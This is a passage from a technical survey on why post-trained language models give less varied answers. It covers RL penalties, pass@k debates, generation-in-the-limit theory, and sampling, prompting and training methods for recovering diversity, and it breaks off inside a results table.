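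GX-Chen and colleagues show that this intuition does not carry over to RL, where changing the penalty also changes the target. With forward KL, the optimum is β π_ref(y)/(λ − R(y)), with λ again chosen so that the probabilities add to one. In the earlier example, this gives 81% to 19% at a β of 0.05 and 95% to 5% at 0.01. Forward KL preserves much more of the second answer at the lower β than reverse KL does, but it doesn't guarantee coverage. GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that coverage depends mainly on the strength of the penalty and on how reward gaps compare with the reference probabilities. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) attributes the loss of coverage more to the usual choice of reverse KL. The example gives some support to both views.

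Some developers leave out the KL penalty. Nothing in the objective then keeps the model from dropping lower-scoring answers. According to *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), maximising expected reward creates the pressure to collapse, and the KL penalty only opposes it. If several answers tie for the highest reward, any division of probability among them is equally good, so chance events in training can decide which ones the model keeps giving.

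The RL stage of Olmo 3 had no KL penalty, yet RL-Zero kept 93% of the base model's distance. The formulas describe the end point of training, and a real run may stop long before then. Most RL-Zero models had also learned little by the time they stopped, and a model that has barely changed will naturally keep its variety. They solved 50% to 61% of the GSM8K problems on the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. But one RL-Zero model trained on code raised its score on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, from 1.6% to 66.5%, and its outputs there were slightly more varied than the base model's. RL can evidently teach a skill without making the outputs more alike by this measure.

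Whichever stage is responsible, the preference for one answer can be extremely strong. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tested prompts that ask a model to choose evenly among several options. More than 94% of responses gave the same option, which the study attributes to post-training for instruction following. In some cases the top option was over a million times as likely as the others (a gap of more than 14 in natural-log probability). At a temperature of 2, it would still be about 1,100 times as likely.

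### Removed errors and lost answers

Some of the lost variety is mistakes. If a base model gives eight correct answers and eight different wrong ones, and post-training makes all 16 correct, the answers will be more alike even if the model has lost no valid method. Karouzos and colleagues separate the two effects on six tasks with checkable answers. They compute the average distance between outputs once for all 16 and once for only the correct ones, if there are at least two. A drop among the correct outputs is real narrowing, and the rest of the overall drop comes from removing errors.

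The table compares the base model with the finished Instruct model. The fourth column divides the drop among correct outputs by the drop among all outputs. The last column gives the researchers' own estimate of the share of the drop that is real narrowing.

| Task | Distance, all outputs | Distance, correct outputs | Share from these figures | Published share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following format rules) | 0.349 → 0.154 | 0.333 → 0.155 | 91% | 83% |
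| MATH, algebra | 0.146 → 0.057 | 0.119 → 0.057 | 70% | 57–64% |
| GSM8K | 0.172 → 0.078 | 0.135 → 0.074 | 65% | 57–64% |
| MATH, geometry | 0.198 → 0.101 | 0.145 → 0.087 | 60% | 57–64% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 0.291 → 0.069 | 0.196 → 0.058 | 62% | 38% |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 0.411 → 0.093 | 0.123 → 0.091 | 10% | under 10% |

The two estimates differ most on MBPP, perhaps because the published shares combine several models. Both are highest on IFEval and lowest on HumanEval. IFEval checks only the format, so a model can pass in many ways, and most of the variety it lost was valid. On HumanEval the base model rarely wrote a working program, so most of its variety came from failures.

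The HumanEval figure is also the least certain. The base model's correct outputs come from the few problems it solved at least twice, which were probably the easiest, while Instruct's come from nearly all the problems. Easy problems may allow fewer solutions, which would make the base model look less varied than it is and hide some narrowing. A fairer comparison would use only the problems both models solved.

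The base model's correct answers weren't very varied either, with an effective number of 1.7 on GSM8K compared with 1.3 for Think. But the difference still affects how much repeated sampling helps. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy on GSM8K from 56% to 80%, while Think gained 0.4 points, partly because it was already right 93% of the time. On TruthfulQA, taking the most common answer lowered every model's accuracy because the models had converged on the misconception.

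Stories and questions about values have no answer key, so the same split isn't possible for them. On story prompts, the effective number of outputs fell from 6.9 to 2.6, and a judge model preferred the finished models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. Many of the lost stories were probably bad, but we can't tell from this comparison how many good ones were also lost.

### Whether reinforcement learning loses solutions

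Researchers separately debate whether RL with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check scores each answer as right or wrong, reduces the number of problems a model can solve. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with their RL-trained versions using pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 percentage points ahead of its RL-trained version at 128 attempts.

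An example with two problems shows how such a crossover can happen. Suppose a base model solves the first on 30% of attempts and the second on 2%, and RL changes these rates to 90% and 0%. The average score for one attempt rises from 16% to 45%. With 256 attempts, the base model almost certainly solves both problems, while the RL-trained model can solve only the first.

Lucky guesses could inflate the base models' scores, so the researchers read the reasoning on the hardest GSM8K problems that each model had solved. The base model had at least one correct chain of reasoning for 24 of 25 problems, and the RL-trained model for 23 of 25. The base models also assigned fairly high probability to the RL-trained models' reasoning. Yue and colleagues concluded that current RL makes models more reliable at producing solutions they could already reach, but doesn't add new ones. In their tests, training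 on a stronger model's solutions could add new ones. The paper was a runner-up for best paper at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025.

Several replies in 2026 tested parts of this conclusion. Yang (2026) asked in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* whether the crossovers could be noise. Scores at neighbouring values of k use the same attempts, so even a long stretch in which the base model leads may provide little independent evidence. Yang required clear evidence that the RL-trained model led at smaller k and trailed at larger k. Of nine public models, including four that Yue and colleagues had relied on, only one met this standard, and only narrowly. None met it after correcting for testing several models.

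Short limits on response length added to the confusion by hiding part of what one base model could do. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, it ran out of space on 30.6% of its attempts, compared with 12.2% for its RL-trained version, and every unfinished answer counted as wrong. On the same 1,000 problems, there was no crossover at 8,000 tokens, an uncertain one at 16,000 and a clear one at 32,000.

Yang then collected 1,060 competition problems that did not overlap with the training data and allowed 32,000 tokens. Two models with 1.5 billion parameters showed clear crossovers, at between about 10 and 60 attempts, while two models with 7 billion parameters showed no clear loss. One of the smaller models was ProRL, whose developers had argued that longer RL expands what a model can solve. The evidence therefore supports a small loss in some models, but not the general rule that the original curves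 suggested.

The loss came from a small group of problems. The base model solved each of two problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After RL, one model solved the first in 105 of 128 and never solved the second. Across the models, RL improved results on hard problems on average, but on 2% to 3% of the problems that the base model could solve, the trained models kept repeating one wrong answer. They usually still failed when given up to 4,096 tokens of a correct solution. The two average scores don't show these cases. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends separately counting the problems that the base model solved and the trained model no longer solves.

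RL may also add solutions. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed problems that a base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during RL, but as training continued, the loss of other problems increasingly offset the gain. The study overstates this result by describing the gained problems as ones the base model could not reach at all. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row, so a second batch from the same base model would also have solved some of them. Limiting training to problems that the model had failed in all eight training attempts gave a stronger result, raising pass@256 above the base model's score on difficult benchmarks.

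*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) offers a way to reconcile the findings. It proves that a crossover occurs if and only if RL lowers the success rate on the hardest problems and the test contains enough of them. Very hard problems decide the result at large k because the easier ones are already solved. In 256 attempts, a problem with a 1% success rate has a 92% chance of being solved at least once, while one with a 0.01% success rate has a 2.5% chance. Two research groups can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same training method if their tests contain different numbers of very hard problems.

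The models in this debate have at most 32 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the largest systems or for much longer training. In a controlled experiment starting from one 1.5-billion-parameter model, Yang found that models trained with four versions of RL fell behind the base model at about 200 attempts and stayed behind up to 4,096. A model trained by SFT stayed ahead throughout.

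This is compatible with the Olmo 3 results, where SFT caused the largest loss of variety, because how alike a model's answers are and how many problems it can solve are different quantities. On geometry problems, the distance between Think's answers was only 62% of the base model's, yet the share of problems solved in 16 attempts rose from 50% to 60%. On TruthfulQA, both measures fell: the distance to 21% of the base model's, and the share of questions with at least one correct answer in 16 from 28.5% to 19.3%.

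## Whether avoiding errors must reduce breadth in theory

Post-training often makes a model's answers both more accurate and more alike. Changing the data or the objective would achieve little if every way of eliminating errors also reduced breadth. A branch of learning theory called language generation in the limit studies whether this tradeoff is unavoidable. Its impossibility results hold for any architecture and any amount of computing power, because they concern only what a learner can infer from examples.

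### Retreating to safety

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, describe a game between an adversary and a generator. A language here is any infinite set of strings, such as all the grammatical sentences of English. Both players know a possibly infinite list of candidate languages. The adversary secretly picks one as the target and reveals its strings one by one, in any order, but must eventually reveal every string in it. After each reveal, the generator outputs a string of its own. It succeeds if, from some point on, it outputs only strings in the target that the adversary has not yet revealed. The generator gets no feedback on whether its outputs are correct.

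Success in this game is called validity, which means 100% precision after a finite number of errors. Breadth, the counterpart of recall, is how much of the target the generator produces.

A generator that uses the first candidate on the list until an example contradicts it can keep making errors forever if that candidate is too broad. If the candidate contains all whole numbers and the target is the even numbers, every example fits, and the generator can go on producing odd numbers. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm therefore selects narrower candidates. They call a candidate critical if it contains every string shown so far and is a subset of every earlier candidate that also contains them. At step t, the algorithm takes the last critical candidate among the first t and outputs its smallest string that the adversary has not shown.

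Suppose the candidates are the multiples of 1, 2, 4 and 8, in that order, and the target is the multiples of 2.

| Step | Adversary shows | Last critical candidate | Generator outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | multiples of 1 | 1 (invalid) |
| 2 | 16 | multiples of 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 24 | multiples of 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 32 | multiples of 8 | 40 |
| 5 | 4 | multiples of 4 | 12 |
| 6 | 2 | multiples of 2 | 6 |

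Every output after step 1 is valid. Once the target is critical and among the candidates under consideration, any critical candidate further down the list is a subset of it, so strings from the last one are safe. The generator can therefore avoid errors without identifying the target. But by step 4 it produces only multiples of 8, a quarter of the even numbers, because all four examples also fit that candidate. Multiples of 8 belong to every candidate, so a generator that produced nothing else would never make an error. They resemble the safe, familiar statements that a model can make with little information about what the user wants.

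The retreat is temporary here because the adversary must eventually show 4 and 2, which rule out the narrower candidates. The same happens with any finite list, so a permanent loss of breadth requires an infinite one. In one such list, the first candidate, which is also the target, is all the positive whole numbers. For each n there is also a candidate "up to n", which contains the numbers from 1 to n and all the powers of 10. The adversary shows 1, 10, 2, 100, 3, 1,000 and so on. When it has shown 1, 2, 3 and some powers of 10, "up to 3" still fits, and the only unseen numbers in it are larger powers of 10. When 4 appears, the algorithm moves to "up to 4", where the same is true. The generator's first output is 2, and all its later outputs are powers of 10. It never makes an error, but it produces only six of the first million numbers.

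*Dense Language Generation Made Simple* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an equivalent in English. A generator could write a sentence that calls itself good, then repeat it forever, adding one more "very" each time. Every sentence would be new and grammatical.

### When validity and full breadth conflict

Kleinberg and Mullainathan left open whether a better algorithm could avoid this loss. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, proved that for most interesting lists no algorithm can, if breadth means producing everything. They replace the adversary with random examples from the target. After n examples, the generator has a support, which is the set of all strings it could output. They define two properties:

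- The generator is consistent if, as n grows, the probability that its support contains an invalid or already shown string falls to zero.
- It has breadth if, as n grows, the probability that its support contains every unseen string of the target rises to one.

The support of a generator with both properties eventually becomes exactly the unseen part of the target. If the list of candidates is not identifiable in the limit, no generator can have both properties, however slowly it learns. This theorem applies to generators for which a computer can always decide whether a given string is in the support. That covers any system that writes one token at a time with a finite computation for each, including a language model that uses tools.

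A list is identifiable if some algorithm can always work out, after finitely many examples, which candidate is the target. Dana Angluin showed in 1980 that this is possible exactly when every candidate has a finite "tell-tale" set of strings. A candidate's tell-tale is a subset of it that is not contained in any smaller candidate within it. For the multiples of 2, the number 2 is enough, because neither the multiples of 4 nor those of 8 contain it. In the infinite list above, the set of all whole numbers has no tell-tale, because any finite set of whole numbers also fits "up to n", where n is the largest number in the set.

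*Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (Charikar and Pabbaraju, 2024) gives a short proof of impossibility for the list consisting of the set of all integers and, for each integer, the set of that integer and everything above it. The argument also works for the powers of 10. Suppose a generator always ends up with exactly the right support. The adversary first shows only strings from "up to 1". Because that could be the target, the generator must eventually restrict itself to it. The adversary then shows 2 and continues with strings from "up to 2" until the generator restricts itself to those, and so on. Every whole number eventually appears, so the target is all the whole numbers. But the generator has restricted itself to a narrow candidate infinitely many times, so it never settles on the right support, which contradicts the assumption.

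Letting the generator miss a few strings doesn't help much. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On Characterizations for Language Generation*, first removed the condition that a computer can decide the support, so the impossibility result covers every generator. They then allowed the generator to miss any finite number of strings. This makes the task possible for some lists, such as all the integers plus every set that lacks exactly one integer, but not for the regular languages, which are the patterns that a machine with a fixed, finite memory can recognise and are far simpler than human languages. If the generator must also stop changing at some point, as a finished model does, the relaxed requirement is no easier to meet than the full one.

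### What negative examples change

The impossibility disappears if the generator also sees strings labelled as invalid. Kalavasis and colleagues show that it can then have both consistency and breadth for every countable list, meaning every list whose candidates can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The method, which goes back to E. Mark Gold's work in 1967, is to always choose the first candidate that agrees with all the labels seen so far. If the target is "up to 3", the label "4 is invalid" rules out the set of all whole numbers. If the target is all the whole numbers, no label ever contradicts that candidate, so the generator keeps it. The generator doesn't need to choose a narrower candidate as a precaution, because a label will eventually rule out any guess that is too broad.

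Kalavasis and colleagues take this as theoretical support for human feedback in post-training. The result shows that feedback makes breadth possible, but not that training on feedback will produce it. Preference training narrowed the answers of Olmo 3 Instruct, for example. Gold's method also assumes that every string eventually receives a correct label, whereas a preference comparison only ranks two responses, and the lower-ranked one may be valid.

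A generator that can ask about particular strings may need far fewer labels. *On the Sample Complexity of Language Generation in the Limit* (2026) shows that on a finite list each question can eliminate at least one candidate if the generator asks about a string that belongs to one of two remaining candidates but not the other. In the example with multiples, it could ask about 2 after the first four examples, and the answer "valid" would rule out the multiples of 4 and 8. Asking about 1 would rule out the multiples of 1, so two questions would replace the long wait for the adversary to show 2. But *Query Feedback and Teaching for Stable and Certifiable Language Generation* (2026) describes a list for which a generator can settle on valid output without any feedback, yet cannot certify that it has done so even if it can ask questions.

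### Keeping a share of the target

Full breadth means producing every valid answer, which few users need. In *Density Measures for Language Generation*, Kleinberg and Wei (2025) ask what share of the target a generator can produce if it must eventually stop making errors. They put the target's strings in a fixed order, for example by importance, and compute the share of the first N that the generator ever outputs. As N grows, this share may keep rising and falling. The upper density is the highest level it keeps returning to, and the lower density is the lowest, so a guarantee about the lower density is stronger.

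The original algorithm can have a density of zero, as in the example with powers of 10. Kleinberg and Wei designed one whose lower density is at least 1/8 for every countable list. *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration* (2025) raised the guarantee to 1/2, the highest possible in this game. If the adversary shows only part of the target, the guarantee is half the density of that part, so if the examples cover 40% of the target, the guarantee is 20%.

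The limit of 1/2 would apply even if the generator knew the target, so it does not come from avoiding errors. It arises because the adversary can always show the smallest string that neither player has used, and a string it has shown no longer counts as new. With C outputs per example instead of one, the corresponding limit is C/(C + 1), or about 91% for ten outputs. Cai and colleagues also show that a randomized generator can reach 1 − 1/e, about 63%, if the adversary fixes its order in advance. Their generators can meet either guarantee for several orders of importance at once, so serving one user need not reduce coverage for another who ranks the answers differently.

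These results are compatible with the impossibility theorem because the two measure different things. Kalavasis and colleagues require the support to be right at every step after some point, while density counts everything the generator outputs over an endless run. During that run, the generator's working guess can alternate between broad and narrow. Kleinberg and Wei prove that on some lists, a guess that stays inside the target and is broad infinitely often must keep moving between the whole target and an ever smaller share of it.

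Cai and colleagues' algorithm keeps its breadth by delaying its move to narrower candidates. It extends its search down the list only after its current guess has survived for a long time, and the required time grows exponentially. In the example with powers of 10, it would spend long periods guessing that the target is all the whole numbers and would output many small ones. If the target were actually "up to 3", this delay would cause extra errors at the start. There would be finitely many, but the theorem sets no limit that applies to every case, so it guarantees precision only in the long run and allows many errors before then.

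Allowing errors to continue forever doesn't necessarily increase breadth. Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, studied generators that may keep making errors at a limited rate. For countable lists, lasting errors bring no gain, because a density of 1/2 is already achievable without them. Some larger collections become possible only with lasting errors, while for others the density stays at zero however many errors the generator makes. They also note that a generator can have a low error rate even if most of its distinct strings are wrong, provided it repeats the correct ones often enough. Repetition inflates precision in ordinary answers in the same way.

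### Gaps that an average hides

A set of outputs can cover a large share of the whole and still have large gaps. Suppose it misses one item at position 2, two items starting at position 4, three starting at position 8, with the position doubling and the gap growing by one each time. It misses only 190 of the first million or so items, about 0.02%, and this percentage keeps falling even though the gaps grow without limit. If neighbouring items concern the same subject, a gap could be an entire topic that the generator never mentions.

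Lower Banach density, a local measure, detects such gaps. It is the worst coverage among all stretches of a given length, taken in the limit as that length grows. For the set just described, it is zero. *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) showed that validity and breadth can conflict by this measure. For some countable lists, the local density must be zero, though the ordinary density can still be 1/2.

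In *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation*, Kleinberg and Wei (2026) worked out exactly when this happens for items arranged in a line. Narrower candidates divide the target into layers. The generator can safely use a layer only after the adversary shows a string from it, which rules out a narrower candidate, so the adversary always takes the first string in each layer. If a stretch of ten strings consists of five layers of two, the generator can get one string from each layer, or half the stretch. If every string is its own layer, the adversary takes all ten. Depending on the list, the best guaranteed local density for a target can be any value from 0 to 1/2, and a single generator can achieve the best value for every target on the list.

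That is no longer true when items have two or more coordinates, as texts do when an embedding model represents them. Kleinberg and Wei construct a list of targets for which one generator can guarantee a local density of 1/4 for a special target, and another can guarantee 1/2 for each of the rest. But if a single generator guarantees x for the special target and y for each of the rest, x + y can't exceed 1/2. A generator that guarantees 1/2 for the rest therefore can't guarantee any positive density for the special one.

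### How far this applies to real models

Kalavasis and colleagues proved the impossibility theorem for random examples, so it does not depend on an adversary choosing the training data. The theorem's assumption that the generator gets no feedback is more important, because many deployed models can run tests, look things up or receive corrections. With a perfect checker, a generator could go through all strings in order and output only those that pass, which would give full breadth without errors. Proof checkers come close to this for mathematics, and tests do so less reliably for programs. Nothing comparable exists for essays or research ideas.

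Breadth in the theorem also differs from the variety that users notice, because it depends on which strings a generator can output, not how often it outputs them. A language model that samples from its full probabilities gives every string a nonzero chance. By this definition it has perfect breadth even if it compares time to a river in 85 of 100 answers, but it is not consistent, because it can also output invalid strings. Many systems cut off unlikely tokens, which removes some errors along with some valid answers, and the theorem's conflict between consistency and breadth then becomes relevant. But the theorem can't explain why a model gives one valid answer much more often than another that it can also identify as valid.

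Every language in the game is also infinite, and the guarantees set no limit on how long success takes. A subject with 40 valid points is finite, so the theorem doesn't prevent a model from listing all 40 without an error. And it doesn't apply to someone who would accept 90% precision in return for much higher recall. Kalavasis and colleagues point to experiments by Allen-Zhu and Li with small GPT models and artificial grammars as a sign that imperfect validity and imperfect breadth can coexist.

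The theorems rule out a universal method that learns only from valid examples and is guaranteed to end up producing every valid answer and no invalid ones. Information about which answers are invalid can remove that limit, but more valid examples can't. The theorems don't show that a model must be as repetitive as current ones are, and the density results show that avoiding errors need not reduce output to a vanishing share of the valid answers.

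Kalavasis and colleagues left open the question of how much of the target a generator must miss, at minimum, if it may make errors at a given rate. This question is closer to practice, and its answer would set a theoretical limit on the combinations of error rate and breadth a system can reach. The density results cover only the case where errors eventually stop.

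## Getting a wider range of answers by prompting, sampling and training

Anyone who uses a model through an API (the interface for programs) can rewrite the prompt and often change the sampling settings. These changes take effect immediately and cost little. Changing the training is slow and expensive, and it requires access to the model's weights. Prompting and sampling changes are therefore worth trying first, although the easiest one, raising the temperature, is also the least effective.

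### Why a higher temperature seldom adds valid answers

The simplest way to produce text is greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token. It returns the same answer every time and can get stuck repeating itself. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2020), Holtzman and colleagues showed that language models of the time could repeat a phrase endlessly, because each repetition made the next more likely. Drawing tokens at random breaks the loop, but it sometimes picks a token that makes no sense, and the rest of the text then builds on it. Their solution, top-p sampling, draws only from the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number of the most likely tokens, and min-p keeps every token whose probability is at least a set fraction of the most likely token's.

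All three rules rank the tokens and cut the list somewhere. Suppose a model has written "Time is a" and gives these probabilities to five possible next words:

| Rank | Next word | Valid? | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | river | yes | 70% | 45% |
| 2 | thief | yes | 15% | 21% |
| 3 | the | no | 8% | 15% |
| 4 | weaver | yes | 5% | 12% |
| 5 | of | no | 2% | 8% |

Cutting the list after the second word loses "weaver", and cutting it after the fourth keeps both "weaver" and "the", so no cutoff keeps all the valid words without an invalid one. Top-p with the common setting of 0.9 does worst here because it keeps the first three words, which include "the" but not "weaver". Doubling the temperature raises "weaver" from 5% to 12%, but it also raises the combined probability of the two invalid words from 10% to 23%. Temperature never changes the order of the words, so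 "the" stays more likely than "weaver" at every setting.

Invalid words are a bigger problem with a real vocabulary because there are so many of them. If one token has 99% of the probability and 10,000 nonsensical tokens share the rest equally, about half of all draws will be nonsense at a temperature of 1.5, and about 91% at a temperature of 2.

Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, tested whether real models rank tokens this badly. They added each candidate token to a partial text, let the model finish the text greedily, and had a judge model decide whether the result was valid. In a story by a Qwen3.5 model, they followed the ranking down to position 80,000. Precision fell sharply near the top, but recall kept rising slowly much further down, so many valid tokens were scattered among invalid ones. The trade-off between precision and recall was worse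 at the second and third tokens, and larger models did only slightly better than small ones.

They then estimated how much the bad ranking reduces variety. They tuned each sampling rule to produce the most varied texts possible while keeping at least 80% of them valid. The average distance between texts was 0.25 with no cut-off or with top-p, 0.29 with min-p and 0.33 with top-k. A perfect filter, which removed every invalid token and no valid ones, reached 0.40 when applied to only the first two tokens of each text. The results varied by 0.11 to 0.15 from case to case, so the order of the three practical rules is uncertain. But the perfect filter's result suggests that the model assigns probability to valid alternatives that ranking alone can't separate from invalid ones.

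Even with a perfect ranking, the probabilities usually fall too steeply. If only the top two tokens are valid and each token is a tenth as likely as the one above it, the valid tokens get 99% of the draws. But the first gets ten times as many as the second, which gives an effective number of 1.36 out of 2. Over ten such choices, 90% of the texts will be valid, but their effective number will be only about 2% of all the valid texts. Raising the temperature until each token is half as likely as the one above it would increase that 2% to 57%, but only 6% of the texts would be valid. Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove that when probabilities fall by a constant factor like this, requiring nearly perfect validity makes the share of valid texts covered shrink exponentially with the number of choices.

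Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025) also found limits to temperature when they measured precision and recall directly in *Improving Diversity in Language Models*. In almost every test, lowering the temperature raised precision and reduced recall, but raising it did much less to increase recall. On stories and competitive programming problems, recall rose little or not at all before it declined. On a toy task with a known set of right answers, each a pair of two-digit numbers with the remainder of their product, recall rose at first and later fell to zero.

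For some choices, the highest temperature an API allows is too low to produce the intended odds. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, GPT-4o had to pick between options at stated odds, such as 70% to 30%. When the options' natural-log probabilities differ by 14, a 70/30 split requires shrinking that gap to 0.85. This takes a temperature of about 17, but the API allowed at most 2.

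For some tasks, the model does rank all the valid tokens above the invalid ones. This happened when Llama 3.1 8B had to name a random US state, so cutting the list just after the last valid token allowed a high temperature to spread the answers evenly without adding errors. None of the usual truncation rules cut the list there. A developer who knows the valid answers can more easily have the program pick one at random and pass it to the model.

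### Asking for several answers at once

Several answers in one response usually vary more than separate samples do, because the model can avoid repeating what it has already written. Zhang and colleagues use this in a method called verbalized sampling, which prompts the model for several answers at once, each with its probability. In their example, five separate requests for a joke about coffee all produced the same one, in which the coffee filed a police report because it got mugged. A single request for five coffee jokes with their probabilities produced five different jokes.

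They assume that post-training has made the model return the most typical response to any request. Asked for one joke, the model would then return one particular joke. Asked for five, it would return different jokes, since people rarely write a list that repeats one item. Asked for jokes with probabilities, they argue, it should return an answer that resembles the spread of jokes the base model learned from its training text.

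In creative writing, the method gave 1.6 to 2.1 times the diversity of direct requests, with the same total number of responses. It recovered 66.8% of the base model's diversity and raised human evaluation scores by 25.7%. The more capable models tested, such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, gained more than the smaller ones. Quality fell when a single call asked for too many responses, so Zhang and colleagues typically asked for five at a time and repeated the call. With calls of that size, a developer who needs only one story per user still pays to generate five.

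The probabilities in verbalized sampling probably add little. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared verbalized sampling with asking for all the answers, using questions whose valid answers are known. The table shows the share of the valid answers that each prompt produced within 100 answers.

| Prompt | Llama 8B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for all answers | 92.4% | 92.8% |
| The same, with probabilities | 93.8% | 87.2% |
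| System prompt, without probabilities | 83.0% | 76.3% |
| System prompt, with probabilities (original method) | 89.3% | 77.6% |

Adding probabilities helped Llama in both forms, by 1 to 6 percentage points. GPT-4o gained one point in one form and lost almost six in the other. Moving the instruction to the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, made a larger difference to GPT-4o than the probabilities did. These tests used simple questions and only two models, neither of them recent, so the result may not carry over to stories. But tests of random choice with GPT-4o also suggest that asking for probabilities adds little to asking for a list. With eight prompts that asked for one choice per call, GPT-4o's answers missed the stated odds by 0.43 to 0.52 on average, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is no overlap. They missed by 0.03 both when the prompt asked for a list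 of examples and when it asked for probabilities.

That comparison overstates how well both successful prompts work, since the odds were in the prompt and the model only had to write them out. A survey is a harder test because the model has to produce the distribution without being given it. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* used 100 opinion questions with real results from American respondents. Researchers often simulate such surveys by giving a model one persona per call and adding up the replies. The results of that approach differed from the real ones by 0.46, compared with 0.22 for a single request for the whole distribution. The model evidently had information about the spread of opinion that its separate replies did not reflect.

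When a model states a probability for each answer it lists, a program can use those probabilities to pick an answer at random, which the model does badly. Users can also get less typical answers by asking for five responses with probabilities below 0.05, or below 0.001. The probabilities are not very reliable, though. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a model asked for a US state gave California a probability of 0.25 and Vermont 0.12, which matches neither an even choice among the 50 states nor one weighted by population.

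### Choosing a direction before doing the work

For long outputs such as websites, asking for several brief proposals and building only one takes much less computation than generating several finished versions, which is practical for short outputs such as jokes. Anthropic recommends this in its guide for Claude Opus 4.8, which has a strong default web design style of cream backgrounds, serif headings and a terracotta accent. With the suggested prompt, the model proposes four visual directions, each with a background colour, an accent colour, a typeface and a one-line rationale, and the user picks one. According to the guide, this produces meaningfully different directions across runs and should replace temperature for developers who relied on it for design variety, but the guide gives no measurements. The approach resembles separating fault-finding from filtering in code review, except that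 the second step selects for taste.

Telling the model what to avoid works less well. Anthropic observes that instructions such as "don't use cream" tend to move Opus 4.8 to another fixed palette. Similarly, GPT-4o gave 42 in 78% of calls when asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, and 37 in 52% of calls when told not to pick 42.

Banning a model's most common answer leaves the other answers in their old proportions. If a model compares time to a river 85% of the time, to a thief 10% and to something else 5%, then banning rivers would make it choose the thief two times in three. If a thousand users each ban the river once, most of them will get the thief. Repeated bans help a single user get more varied answers, as Kirsten and colleagues showed with growing lists of excluded names.

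A detailed description of what the user does want is more reliable. Anthropic's example specifies a silver-grey palette with exact colour codes, a square typeface with wide spacing, and four-pixel corners. This avoids the model's default style, but all the variety then comes from the person who wrote the description.

### Rewording the request

Schaeffer and colleagues found that a small change of wording can also change the answers. They tested five alternatives to "Write a metaphor about time", in which they added the word "creative", asked for something original and memorable that avoids clichés, asked for inspiration from an unexpected domain, told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery, or told it to consider what most language models would write and then choose a different approach. They fixed the wordings in advance and ran each on the same 12 topics and 15 models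 as before, with 50 responses per combination.

They measured variety within each model, between models and across all responses. Each rewording produced more variety than the plain prompt in 80% to 92% of the comparisons. The poet prompt did best, raising the effective rank (the number of directions in which the embeddings vary) from 17.4 to 28.9 within a model and from 43.7 to 120.2 across all responses. Longer answers can't explain this, because the poet prompt produced the shortest ones. The gain between models was smaller, and it disappeared when measured by average distance.

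It is less clear whether the responses contained more ideas. Claude Fable 5 sorted them by their core idea. The effective number of ideas per topic was 3.3 with the plain prompt and 4.0 with the two strongest rewordings, a difference that could easily be chance. Among the responses that Fable 5 could classify, the share expressing the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%, but the share of responses it could not classify rose from 20% to between 39% and 45%. Those responses might contain unusual images that fit no existing label, in which case the count understates the gain, or they might be too obscure to express a clear idea. A human reader could have told which, but nobody rated the quality of the responses.

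A developer can apply such a wording to every user by putting it in the system prompt. This probably works best if the wording varies, because otherwise every user gets the same poet's favourite images. Several methods bring in variation from outside the model for this reason. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that mixing languages across samples raises the limit on how varied a model's answers can get and broadens the cultural knowledge and values they cover. String Seed of Thought uses random strings as a source of randomness. In the survey simulations, shuffling the order of the options and the phrasing of the question from call to call reduced the error by 21% at no extra cost. Asking for the whole distribution reduced the error much more, but shuffling still yields a separate reply for each simulated person.

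### Training a model to cover more

Developers who can train a model can also change the loss, the quantity that training reduces. The standard loss for a token is −log Q, where Q is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Verine and colleagues propose a loss called c-Div, which multiplies this by Q raised to the power 1 − α. With α at 1.4, a token that the model gave 1% counts 6.3 times as much as under the standard loss, while a token at 90% counts almost the same. The model therefore learns more from continuations to which it had given low probability. An existing method called GOLD uses α = 0.5, which has the opposite effect. On stories, it produced a precision of 99.3% and a recall of 0.2%. Verine and colleagues also propose λ-PR, a loss that skips tokens whose probability is already above a threshold.

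The table shows the best recall achieved without ruining precision on each of two tasks. For the stories, precision and recall compare regions of embeddings, as in earlier work by Le Bronnec and colleagues. For the programs, Verine and colleagues define precision as pass@1 and recall as pass@100 minus pass@1. The last column adds these two, which gives pass@100.

| Task and model | Loss | Precision | Recall | pass@100 |
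|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, Olmo 1B | standard | 81.4% | 8.9% | – |
| | λ-PR | 81.3% | 12.6% | – |
| Stories, Llama 3.2 3B | standard | 77.4% | 8.1% | – |
| | λ-PR | 59.9% | 19.0% | – |
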